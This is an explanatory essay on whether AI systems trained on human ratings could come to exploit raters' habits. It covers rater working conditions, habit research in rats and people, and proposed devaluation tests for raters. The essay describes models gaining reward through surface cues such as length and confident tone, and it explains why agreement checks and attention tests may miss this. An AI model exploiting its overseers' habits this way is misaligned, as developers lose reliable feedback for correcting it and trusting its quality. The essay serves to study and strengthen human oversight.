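# Could AI systems exploit the habitual responses of the human raters who oversee them

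## What raters do and why habit might matter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, especially the large language models behind chatbots, to produce outputs that people prefer. A company pays or asks people, called raters, to score a model's outputs or choose the better of two. Developers use these judgements to train the model and to check whether the training worked. The method caught on because people can often recognise a good answer even when nobody can write a formula for what makes it good.

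Recognising a good answer takes attention, but rating is repetitive. Someone who judges hundreds of similar items may stop checking each one and start to answer by routine. A model rewarded for approval might then gain from that routine without doing its tasks any better. Decades of research on human judgement bear on this worry. However, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including some from the UK AI Security Institute, observes that researchers have rarely applied that literature to the open-ended judgement of text, which is the work chatbot raters do.

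### From a rating to a trained model

RLHF starts with a model that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue text. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers. The model then writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater records which is best by some criterion, such as helpfulness. When several raters judge the same answers, the developer combines their judgements into one, for instance by majority vote, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes.

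*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a pairwise choice may hide how strong the preference was. It also hides how the rater arrived at that preference. A rater who checked every claim in both answers and a rater who glanced at their length produce the same data if they pick the same answer.

From these marks the developer fits a reward model, a second model that predicts raters' judgements. It gives each answer a numerical score *r*, and the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

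P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts an even split. When answer A scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, a model that fits this exactly will score the longer answer about 0.4 points higher, whatever the raters' reason was.

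In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty discourages large changes to the language model. Raters never read most of these answers, because the reward model scores them instead. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model but still train on people's recorded choices.

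Companies usually repeat this RLHF sequence. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. In later rounds, raters judge outputs that earlier ratings have already shaped, and a habit that slightly biases their judgement has more than one chance to affect the model.

### What people still judge in 2026

Human choices now supply only part of the training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two substitutes. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI model compares the answers instead of the rater, at a much lower cost. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks the output against something external, for example by running code to see whether it works.

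AI developers still use human raters. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Adversarial testing means trying to provoke a model into bad behaviour. Safety classifiers and evaluation benchmarks also depend on human judgement, as *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) points out, so a fault in that judgement can affect the tools developers use to look for faults.

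For some of the work, AI companies now pay professionals to write down what a good answer contains, because a financial analysis, for example, can't be tested by running it like code. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal about the data company Mercor, follows a worker under the pseudonym Katya. On her first project, several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria, and each task took hours. Her next assignment was closer to ordinary rating. She assessed conversations between users and a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Her induction took place at half past six on a Sunday evening, and she then worked until she could no longer stay awake.

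Raters who spend hours writing criteria have little opportunity to fall into a routine. The worry about habit applies mainly to short judgements of similar items, and there are probably fewer of those per model than there were a few years ago. But the remaining ones may have more influence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions research on combining plentiful but biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data. If developers use human ratings to correct an AI judge, and the raters were answering from habit, the judge could repeat their habit across far more comparisons than they saw.

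A related job belongs to approvers, who allow or refuse single actions that an AI agent proposes.

### Time, pay and checks

Companies publish little about how raters spend a shift, so most of what is known comes from the workers. The most detailed recent account is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. The answers are self-reported, and recruiting through social media and worker networks may have drawn in people with grievances. The sample also mixes raters with content moderators and writers.

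Of these workers, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of that group felt the time was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally, and 33% did so every week. One contractor on Google projects said she checked facts all day under close monitoring, with five minutes per task, and compared herself to a factory worker. Earlier, when Google's chatbot was still called Bard, workers told Bloomberg that they sometimes had as little as three minutes to judge a response, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

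Reliable counts of how many tasks raters complete per shift are scarce. At five minutes each, a rater could complete 96 in an eight-hour day, but no one has reported that figure as a quota, and many raters spend part of the day waiting for tasks.

Raters can lose money by checking carefully. A rater at the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company pays only for the time it has assigned to a task, so someone who spends ten minutes on a five-minute item gets paid for five. Another Telus rater reported a wage of $14 an hour. If both claims hold, a rater who takes twice the assigned time on everything earns $7 an hour. Workers on crowdwork platforms are often paid per task instead, and only if the client accepts the result, according to the Dutch research group SOMO. A rater paid this way earns less per hour by taking longer, and can lose the fee by giving an answer the client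 doesn't expect.

Hourly rates vary widely. The median in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey was $15. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* relays a WIRED story in which workers on Google's AI products alleged that the vendor GlobalLogic first paid $28 to $32 and later brought in new people through agencies at $18 to $22. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a count by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, found platforms in December 2026 advertising typical rates between $24 and $300 an hour for expert work in law, medicine and finance, but nobody knows how many hours people get at those rates. Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, disputes the general criticism. It told AFP in an October 2025 report, carried by CTV News as *Gruelling low paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, that it pays at least the local minimum wage and makes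 its pay bands clear.

Employers do check quality. One Telus worker described a weekly grade based on quality-control tasks, and a GlobalLogic worker reported a required accuracy of 97% with almost no training. Nearly a third of the survey's respondents said an employer had suspended them at some point, usually without pay. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) gives a fuller account of how the team behind a large preference dataset checked its raters. In the training phase, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, and the team removed any rater who failed two or more. A group of raters could move on to the main collection only after passing at least 85% of its tests. The team also asked raters to justify their choices in writing. It removed more than 350 people over the whole project.

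### How a routine could end up in a model

A man who moved house last month is driving home from work, thinking about a phone call, and turns towards his old street at the usual junction. He knows his new address, but the junction triggered the turn. Psychologists call a response a habit when a familiar situation triggers it because of past repetition, regardless of whether the person still wants the result.

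Suppose a rater compares pairs of answers to medical questions. For weeks the longer answer, with its headings and assured tone, has usually been better, so she starts to glance at the shape of the two answers, choose the fuller one and move on. Then the fuller answer gives a dangerous dose, and she doesn't notice. She would have noticed in her first week, when she still deliberated, meaning that she checked each answer against what the rating was supposed to measure. Now she relies on length and assurance, which are surface cues, features that are quick to see but only loosely tied to quality.

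Whether an AI system could exploit such a rater depends on an argument with four premises:

1. The conditions of rating work push raters from deliberation towards habit.
2. Habitual judgement follows surface cues more than it follows quality.
3. Training strengthens whatever raters approve.
4. Ordinary quality checks miss the problem.

If all four hold, systems that learn from ratings may come to benefit from raters' habits. No study has tested all four together, and any of them could fail. The working conditions above, for example, show that raters work quickly and repetitively, but not that they act from habit. A rater with five minutes for an essay may knowingly choose the first answer that looks good enough, because further reading would be unpaid. Researchers call this satisficing. It can lead to the same choice as habit, but it calls for a different remedy. Paying for the extra time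 should help a rater who is satisficing, but might not change the behaviour of one who answers from habit.

An AI system could exploit raters' habits without intending to, or even knowing that raters exist. During training, the model produces many answers, some of which sound slightly more confident than others. If the confident answers score higher, the algorithm makes confident answers more likely, and it does so again at the next step. Some orchids evolved flowers that resemble female bees in a similar way. Male bees responded predictably to the resemblance, so the flowers that had it left more seed. A model that did reason about its raters would raise further concerns.

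Averaging thousands of ratings should cancel out individual raters' lapses if they point in random directions, but not if they all point the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calculates the effect in the second case. If *f* is the share of judgements people make under some distorting condition, and δ is the amount by which that condition changes the probability of choosing a given answer, the average moves by *f* × δ, however many ratings the developer collects. For example, if the condition affects a fifth of judgements and changes the probability by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. These numbers are illustrative, and the paper considers emotional strain and offers no direct evidence from preference raters. But the calculation is the same whatever causes the distortion, so it would also apply to habit.

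They add that raters who work for the same vendor, with the same instructions and timers, may drift in the same direction, in which case a thousand of them supply less information than a thousand independent people. In one of their examples, the raters are in groups of 200 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, and the thousand provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average bias harder to measure but doesn't increase it.

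Habit also weakens the most common check on quality, whether raters agree. Raters who share a habit agree with one another, and their agreement looks like reliability. This check may be less common than one would expect. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review in which most of the major RLHF papers reported no agreement statistics in their methods.

Consistency is also an unreliable sign of careful judgment. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports experiments on two sets of human ratings in which removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This is good evidence that careless or unstable answers lean in a particular direction rather than cancel out. But a rater who always picks the fuller answer is consistent, so this kind of filter would keep her.

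Attention tests catch raters who click at random or barely look at the screen. A rater who habitually picks the fuller answer will pass most tests that resemble her ordinary work, because she does look at the screen and the fuller answer is better in most pairs. To expose her habit, an employer would have to mix in seeded items, which are pairs whose correct judgement it already knows, and choose ones in which the better answer is shorter and plainer.

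## How habit differs from goal-directed control

A seeded pair in which the shorter answer is better can expose a rater who always picks the longer one, but it doesn't show why she does. She may be acting from habit, she may believe that longer answers are usually better, or she may just want to finish her shift. Psychologists have been distinguishing between explanations like these since the early 1980s, first in experiments with rats.

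### Dickinson's rats

In an experiment published in 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whatever the rats did. Away from the lever, the experimenters then made each rat dislike one of the two foods by pairing it with illness. When the rats returned to the lever, pressing it no longer produced anything. Rats that now disliked the earned food pressed less than rats that disliked the free food.

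Both groups had been ill, so illness alone couldn't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned it from pressing the lever, because pressing had never brought them a food they disliked. They must have combined the knowledge that pressing brings this food with the knowledge that the food is now bad. Psychologists call this method outcome devaluation.

Rats with much more training kept pressing a lever for food they no longer valued in a 1985 experiment by Dickinson, which *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood et al., 2021) calls classic.

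The usual definitions come from this work. Behaviour is goal-directed when it depends on both the expectation that a response will produce an outcome and the outcome's current value. A habit, like the driver's turn towards his old street, depends on neither. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues describe two kinds of learned link in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*. Goal-directed control relies on a link between a response and its outcome, while a habit relies on a link between a stimulus and a response, with no outcome in it.

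A habit can still serve a person's goals. Wood et al. give the example of someone who reaches for a seatbelt without thinking about safety. People can also override a habit if they have the motivation and the opportunity. A rater who habitually picks longer answers may therefore choose correctly for weeks, and may override the habit as soon as something makes her look closely.

The devaluation test is limited because it infers habit from the absence of goal-directed control. If an animal keeps pressing, experimenters conclude that it isn't pursuing the outcome and call the behaviour a habit. But Watson and colleagues point out that the animal could also be confused, or trying things out because the food has stopped. Experimenters may also fail to detect a real drop in pressing in a small study, and so report a habit that isn't there.

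Animal habits also depend on how the animals are trained, and raters' work has features of both training that promotes habits and training that doesn't. Rats form habits sooner when food depends on elapsed time than when it depends on how often they press a lever. An hourly wage that stays the same whatever a rater chooses looks more like the first arrangement. However, Watson and colleagues report that habits don't emerge when animals learn two responses with two different outcomes. Raters also choose between two responses, although both usually earn them the same pay.

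### What else can look like habit

A rater may use length as a heuristic, or rule of thumb, because she believes that longer answers are usually more complete. If she hears that a new model pads its travel advice, she stops relying on length to judge that model's answers. But a heuristic can presumably turn into a habit, and then she might keep choosing longer answers even after she stops believing they are more complete.

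A satisficing rater settles for the first good-enough essay because she isn't paid to read further. Unlike a habitual rater, she knows she hasn't finished checking.

An inattentive rater has no settled response. For example, a rater who is half listening to a podcast might miss the word "not" in a safety instruction and approve an answer that gets it backwards, but she might get the same item right the next day. Inattention can still look like habit in a devaluation test, because someone who never noticed that the rules had changed will carry on as before.

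*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a different problem, which survey researchers call a non-attitude, where people answer a question despite having no opinion on it. A rater asked which of two poems is more creative may pick the first because the form requires an answer. She is paying attention, and she has no habitual response to repeat.

Tiredness is a state that can lead to several of these behaviours. A rater who has spent six hours comparing pairs of computer programs, and can no longer keep both in mind, may guess, settle for the first that seems to work, or fall back on habit. Sleep should cure the tiredness, but the habit would remain.

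Expert skill is the easiest to confuse with habit, because both are fast. A pharmacist may spot a tenfold overdose in an AI's answer before she can explain what is wrong. But her response still depends on the dose, and her verdict would change if she learned that the recommended dose had changed. Watson and colleagues note that some researchers who study practised movements use speed as a sign of habit. On Dickinson's definition, speed isn't enough.

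Some psychologists doubt that habit needs its own category. Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska hold that all human action serves goals. On their view, a professor who walks to a doorway he knows is closed still has some leftover goal of using it. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) summarises Bernhard Hommel's version as the claim that people want to act quickly and easily, and that practised actions are quick and easy. If so, the rater who keeps picking longer answers is closer to satisficing than her apparent habit suggests.

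Wood et al. reply that nobody could refute the general claim, because its defenders can always propose another hidden goal. They also cite an experiment in which hungry people practised choosing carrots until it became a habit. The participants kept choosing carrots when M&Ms were available, regardless of their implicit attitudes to the two foods. This is decent evidence against one hidden goal, a liking for carrots, but it doesn't address the goal Hommel proposes, a wish for an easy life.

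### Three formulas

Researchers who build mathematical models of choice have turned the distinction into rules for learning. The simplest rule, model-free learning, keeps a running score *Q* for each response in each situation:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one experience moves the score. If the score Q is 0.5, the reward is 1 and α is 0.1, Q rises to 0.55. Q summarises how rewarding the response has been in the past, but not why.

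Model-based evaluation works out the value of a response at the moment of choice, from what the person expects it to lead to:

V(response) = Σ P(outcome | response) × current value of outcome

Under goal-directed control, a response's value is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. If a response has a 70% chance of producing something worth 10 and a 30% chance of producing something worth 0, its value is 7. If the good outcome becomes worthless, the value drops to 0 immediately, without further experience.

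For years, researchers commonly treated the first formula as habit and the second as goal-directed control. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig objected that both depend on value, whereas a habit is supposed to ignore it. In their account, as Watson and colleagues summarise it, habits come from repetition alone. Each response has a habit strength *H*, which rises when the person makes that response and falls when she makes another:

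H ← H + α(1 − H) for the response chosen

H ← H + α(0 − H) for the response not chosen

These formulas contain no *r*, so whether the response was right doesn't affect the habit. The parameter α sets how quickly new choices overwrite old ones. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration* explains that only the latest choice counts when α = 1, while much older choices still count when α is near 0.

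Consider a rater whose guidelines give credit for length. She compares 50 pairs, picks the longer answer every time, and sees a confirmation every time, which counts as a reward of 1. Let α be 0.1 and let both Q and H start at 0. After *n* choices, H equals 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 0.65 after 10 choices and about 0.995 after 50. (Some researchers start H halfway, as in *Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior*, which would make it 0.997.)

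Now the guidelines change, and length no longer counts. The table shows how much length adds to the longer answer's appeal. The last column assumes that the rater picks the longer answer ten more times and is told each time that the choice was wrong.

| | After 50 choices | Just after the change | After 10 more choices, all marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based value | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model-free score Q | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.35 |
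| Habit strength H | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

Only the model-based value changes when the rater reads the new guidelines. Q doesn't fall until someone corrects her. H rises even as the corrections arrive, because she is still picking the longer answer.

Q and H were identical for the first 50 choices, so nobody could have told by watching her which one was guiding her choices. They diverge only once the reward changes and she finds out. If a rater rarely hears whether she was right, the two may never diverge.

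H falls only if she chooses differently. With these numbers, the shorter answer's habit strength overtakes the longer one's after she chooses the shorter answer seven times in a row. That reversal is probably too easy for a habit that took weeks to form. If α were 0.01, H would take more than 500 choices to reach 0.995 and about 70 opposite choices to reverse.

A strong habit doesn't have to win every time. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, combine the two influences in one formula, here in simplified form:

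P(better response) = σ(θ₁ × difference in value + θ₂ × difference in habit strength)

The function σ is the S-shaped curve that reward models use, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights on value and habit. Suppose the shorter of two answers is better by 1 point of value, θ₁ is 3 and θ₂ is 2. Without any habit, the rater picks the shorter answer 95% of the time. With a habit of strength 0.995 favouring the longer answer, she picks the shorter one 73% of the time. She would still look like a fairly good rater, but nearly all her extra mistakes would favour length.

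Watson and colleagues noted that the value-free theory lacked direct experimental support, but some has appeared since. Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, had 70 people steer a character around a grid for 320 rounds, trying to match a target number of points that kept changing. A model that combined reward-seeking with a tendency to repeat earlier routes best explained their choices. The researchers said they weren't testing habit formation, and the experiment took about an hour.

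In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants. In most of them, people learned by trial and error which of three responses went with each picture. When there were only a few pictures, people avoided repeating their mistakes. When there were six, they did not seem to take their earlier mistakes into account in four of the five datasets that included that many. In two datasets, their late errors tended to be ones they had made before.

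The best explanation combined a short-lived working memory, which used the feedback, with a slow process that strengthened the link between a picture and a response each time the person gave that response, whether it was right or wrong. Neither process could learn the task well alone, but together they produced behaviour that looked like ordinary learning from reward. If something similar happens in rating, correcting a rater who is applying many criteria at once may do less than her employer expects. However, matching six pictures to three responses is much simpler than judging an essay.

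### A devaluation test for raters

The change of guidelines in the example is roughly a devaluation test. Credit for length, an outcome raters used to value, becomes worthless, and the test is whether they keep responding as if it still had value.

*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) offers a template for testing habits in people. It recruited 90 people online to win gold and silver coins by choosing between abstract pictures, at a cost of one cent per choice. After 200 rounds, participants learned that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour would earn them nothing. They then played 20 more rounds with the results hidden, which prevented new learning, as the lever that delivered nothing had for the rats. Someone pursuing money should have stopped paying to play for the worthless colour. The other colour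 served as a comparison.

For raters, the two colours could be two kinds of question, such as medical and travel questions. During a long stretch of ordinary work, length would count in an answer's favour for both kinds. The experimenter would then announce that it no longer counts for medical questions, stop giving feedback, and mix in seeded pairs in which the longer answer is worse. The experimenter would measure how often raters still choose the longer answer to medical questions, and compare this with their choices on travel questions and with the choices of a second group that had rated only a few pairs beforehand.

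Other explanations for apparent habits are hard to rule out. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many supposed habits in human experiments appeared because the devaluation hadn't worked. In earlier studies, people ate a food until they were full and then kept working for more of it, perhaps because they meant to eat it later. The team replaced food with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss, and tested 107 students. Most of them adjusted their behaviour, and those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

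A test of raters would therefore have to check that each person had understood the new guidelines. Raters could explain the guidelines back and judge a few of the seeded pairs with no time limit. A rater who chooses correctly when she has time but picks the longer answer at working speed hasn't misunderstood the guidelines. Paying for the extra minutes would make satisficing less likely, and testing early in the shift would make tiredness less likely. Watson and colleagues warn that a noticeable change between training and test can bring back goal-directed control. Announcing the new guidelines could have this effect, so it might be better to wait a few days before counting mistakes.

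The design also combines two kinds of test. Telling raters that length is worthless devalues an outcome, but using pairs in which the shorter answer is better also changes the correct response to a familiar stimulus, which psychologists call remapping. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports that the two methods gave different results in people, so a test of raters should probably include some pairs of equal quality that differ only in length. The other standard test, which breaks the connection between response and reward, isn't an obvious improvement, given the result that Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

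No one appears to have published a devaluation test with people who rate AI outputs. The nearest proposal is an audit plan by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk to test whether the same rater judges differently under different working conditions. The plan concerns strain and includes predictions and a pilot design. They also explain that existing data can't easily fill the gap, because preference datasets often record when a judgement took place but usually lack the rater's time on task, breaks, workload and earlier items. Without that history, nobody can work out how often the rater had made the same choice before.

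### When checking is worth the effort

If people are capable of both kinds of control, something must determine which one they use. Many theories treat this as a trade-off between accuracy and effort. Working out consequences gives better answers when circumstances change, but it takes time and concentration. Wood et al. describe several such theories, including one in which a separate process, called an arbiter, weighs the strength of a habit against the motivation behind a goal.

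Whether careful checking is worth a rater's effort depends on how reliable the surface cue is. If picking the longer answer is right 90% of the time and careful checking is right 98%, checking gives her 8 more correct judgements per hundred. If picking the longer answer is right only half the time, checking gives her 48 more, six times the gain for the same effort.

*When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people pick up on such differences without instructions. In each round, the 140 participants, psychology students in Ghent, saw one of two pairs of spaceships and had 1.5 seconds to choose a ship. In both pairs, one ship always flew to a red planet and the other to a purple one, and the treasure on each planet slowly changed. A model-free player returns to a ship that has brought good results. A model-based player who gets a good result on the red planet also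 infers that the red-bound ship in the other pair is a good choice.

For the first 125 rounds, one group saw the same pair as in the previous round 80% of the time, so they could do well by repeating themselves. For the other group, the pair switched 80% of the time. Then both groups played another 125 rounds with an even mix. The researchers estimated how much each person relied on model-based values, using a weight *w*:

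Q(net) = w × Q(model-based) + (1 − w) × Q(model-free)

The average weight was 0.79 in the group used to switching and 0.67 in the group used to repetition, a small to medium difference. The repetition group also repeated their previous choices more often regardless of reward, which is closer to habit in the strict sense. However, a second, direct analysis of when people stayed with a planet or left it didn't show the predicted difference between groups. The evidence is therefore suggestive, and it comes from a fast game played for points.

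If the finding carries over to rating, raters who work through a queue of similar pairs would learn that checking is rarely worth the effort, and would apply that lesson to the next queue, even if nobody told them to hurry. Some loss of deliberation would then be a reasonable response to the work, and raters could unlearn it if the work changed. Held and colleagues suspect, however, that such settings are slow to change once learned.

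### Fast judgements aren't always habits

Held and colleagues measured model-free learning, which may have little to do with habit. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* argues that model-free learning depends entirely on reward and so misses the feature that defines a habit. Researchers also disagree about whether model-free learning is habitual or goal-directed. Wagner and colleagues, for example, use the formula for Q as their *goal-directed* component and use repetition to represent habit.

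Gillan and colleagues tested the link directly and found that people who had relied more on model-based learning during the coin game were better at giving up the worthless coins. But the strength of their model-free learning was unrelated to whether they gave the coins up. Model-based learning seems to protect people from acting on outdated values, though it isn't clear that model-free learning produces the habit.

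Passing a devaluation test doesn't prove that someone has worked through the consequences. *Predictive representations* (2024) discusses a third possibility, the successor representation, in which a person stores where each choice usually leads but not the individual steps. She can respond at once when an outcome loses its value, but she needs new experience if the path to the outcome changes. The early devaluation studies changed only the value, so they can't distinguish a successor representation from full model-based reasoning.

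In three preregistered experiments with 2,572 participants, Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025, *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*) challenged the further assumption that quick, automatic reactions are model-free and only deliberate ones are model-based. If the assumption is correct, a rater's first impression can't take account of new guidelines until she has practised with them.

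The evidence for the assumption came largely from an earlier study that Kurdi co-wrote. Participants learned that choosing one invented social group led to a certain shape and then to points, while choosing the other led to a different shape and a loss. They then saw that the first shape now led to a loss and the second to points. When asked, most people could say which group would now earn points, but their automatic preferences stayed the same. The new team repeated this with 751 people and got the same result. They also found that participants considered the first group morally better both before and after the swap, so people might have had a sensible reason to keep preferring it.

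In the second experiment, 989 people played a game about feeding a piglet. Pinecones and seeds powered a machine that dispensed food or water, and either the food or the water made the piglet grow. After 20 rounds, some participants learned that food and water had swapped effects, and others that the aim was now to raise the smallest pig. They saw no pinecones or seeds while learning this. The experimenters then measured automatic preferences using the Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly people sort things when pleasant words share a key with one category or the other. The preference for the item that was originally useful was 0.38 among people who had learned of no change, and 0.21 and 0.22 in the other two groups.

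The third experiment tested 832 people with a different measure. A picture of pinecones or seeds flashed for 75 milliseconds before an abstract painting, and participants judged whether the painting was pleasant. The preference fell from 0.21 to almost zero (0.03) in both groups. In both experiments, people had revised their gut reactions to things they hadn't seen since the news.

This is good evidence that an automatic reaction can reflect what a person has just learned. It's weaker evidence about habit, because 20 rounds of a game are too few to establish one and the experiments measured liking rather than a practised response. A rater who has made thousands of judgements could revise her first impression of long answers and still choose them out of habit.

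Melnikoff and Kurdi suggest two ways new knowledge might affect quick reactions. People may be able to do model-based evaluation automatically, or they may imagine the new situation beforehand and store the results as if they had experienced them. Nobody has yet tested which is right. If the second is, a rater who has time to think through some examples after the guidelines change should adapt better than one who reads the announcement and goes straight back to rating.

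## What repetition, time pressure and tiredness do in the laboratory

The argument about raters assumes that their working conditions push them from deliberation towards habit. Repetition should be the easiest of these conditions to test. Extra training was enough to make Dickinson's rats act out of habit, but psychologists have had great difficulty getting the same result with people.

### Repetition

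For years the only success was an experiment that Tricomi and colleagues published in 2009. Thirty-one people pressed keys to earn two snacks, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they wanted no more. Afterwards, those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to show that extra training makes people less flexible. Each experiment used outcome devaluation after shorter or longer training. The last column of the table gives the Bayes factor, which measures how many times better the results fit one hypothesis than its rival.

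| Task | People | Less training | More training | Evidence that extra training mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | 1.8 to 1 against |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | 1.4 to 1 in favour |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per picture | 160 trials per picture | 4.0 to 1 against |
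| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses | 4.0 to 1 against |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses | 3.7 to 1 against |

None of these ratios is large on its own, but people were clearly flexible. In the shock experiment, after the team disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, participants responded 74% less to that wrist's signal and 2% less to the other wrist's. The noise experiment gives little support to the habit theory despite its ratio, because people who had 96 trials per signal were no less flexible than people who had 4.

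The snack experiments closely followed Tricomi's procedure. In Amsterdam, people who had trained for three days were more likely to report that they pressed "without having to consciously remember to". The pressing may have come to feel more automatic, but they could still stop. People in both cities kept pressing somewhat for the snack they had just eaten their fill of, which could be a sign of habit, but the amount of training didn't change how much they did this.

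Researchers disagree about what that leftover pressing means. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe a later multi-laboratory study by Pool and colleagues, which also found no effect of extra training. Most participants in both groups hadn't cut back at all, and Pool's team concluded that a single day had already made them habitual, so more training could add nothing. Gera and colleagues repeated the experiment in a brain scanner, as Tricomi had done, and reached the same conclusion.

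Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think instead that the snack hadn't lost its value for these people, and that they were acting deliberately. In their own version, which used money, a larger share of students clearly adjusted after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), the opposite of what the habit theory predicts. They suggest that the extra practice helped students understand the task, and therefore the change. They also reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies, and in all three datasets, people whose liking for the devalued outcome had fallen further relative to the other outcome tended to change their behaviour more. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so failed devaluation probably explains only some of the apparent habits.

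So years of experience needn't make a rater inflexible. If she keeps choosing longer answers after the guidelines change, she may not have understood the change, or may not agree with it.

### A small pull towards the familiar

*Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* reports a test for a weaker sign of habit than persisting with a useless response. The researchers trained 220 people over five days to see whether they would lean towards an option simply because they had chosen it often, when nothing else separated it from the alternative.

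In one task, people chose between pairs of shapes worth different numbers of points. Two of the shapes were worth five points. One usually appeared beside a three-point shape, so people usually picked it. The other usually appeared beside a seven-point shape, so people usually passed it over. After 800 training choices, the two five-point shapes appeared together for the first time, and people tended to pick the one they had picked more often.

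The effect was real but small. In the team's statistical model, the difference in points had about ten times the influence of the difference in past choices, and a typical difference in past choices (one standard deviation) would turn an even split into about 56 to 44.

A second task offered no rewards. A frame appeared around one of two abstract figures, and people had half a second to press the matching key. For one pair, the frame marked the same figure 80% of the time. When people could later choose freely, they slightly favoured that figure, though the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.039). They didn't report liking it any more than before. This fits the theory of Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in which habit strength grows with each choice, whether or not the choice is rewarded.

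The support is mixed, however. In the team's planned comparison of mathematical models of people's choices in the points task, a model that learned only from reward fitted most participants best. A model that combined reward with repetition performed best only in a comparison the team added afterwards.

The same people also did four established tests of habit, including two devaluation tests. Their scores on the six tests were at most weakly related, which suggests that the tests don't measure a single tendency. The correlations between the choice measures were close to zero, and the highest between measures of reaction time was 0.20. None of the tests matched what people said about their everyday habits. An employer who wanted to screen out habit-prone raters would therefore have no good test to use, and there may be no general trait to test for.

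The laboratory may also be a poor place to form habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* notes that habits depend heavily on context and form best when practice is spread out, whereas most experiments train people briefly in an unfamiliar room. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took between 18 and 254 days to form a new habit, with an average of 66. A rater who has used the same screen every weekday for six months has had much more practice than anyone in these experiments, and in a more stable setting. The failures to induce habits in three days are therefore weaker evidence about her than about a rater in her first week.

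### Time pressure

Perhaps people in these experiments did form habits but had enough time to override them. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* by controlling how long people had to prepare each response.

Twenty-two people learned which of four keys to press for each of four unfamiliar Phoenician letters. In one condition they practised for 4,000 trials over four days. In the other, with different letters, they practised only until they could answer reliably. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the four letters, and participants learned the new rule with no time limit. They needed about 44 trials to learn it after four days of practice and about 40 after minimal practice, a difference well within chance, so this untimed measure showed no sign of a habit.

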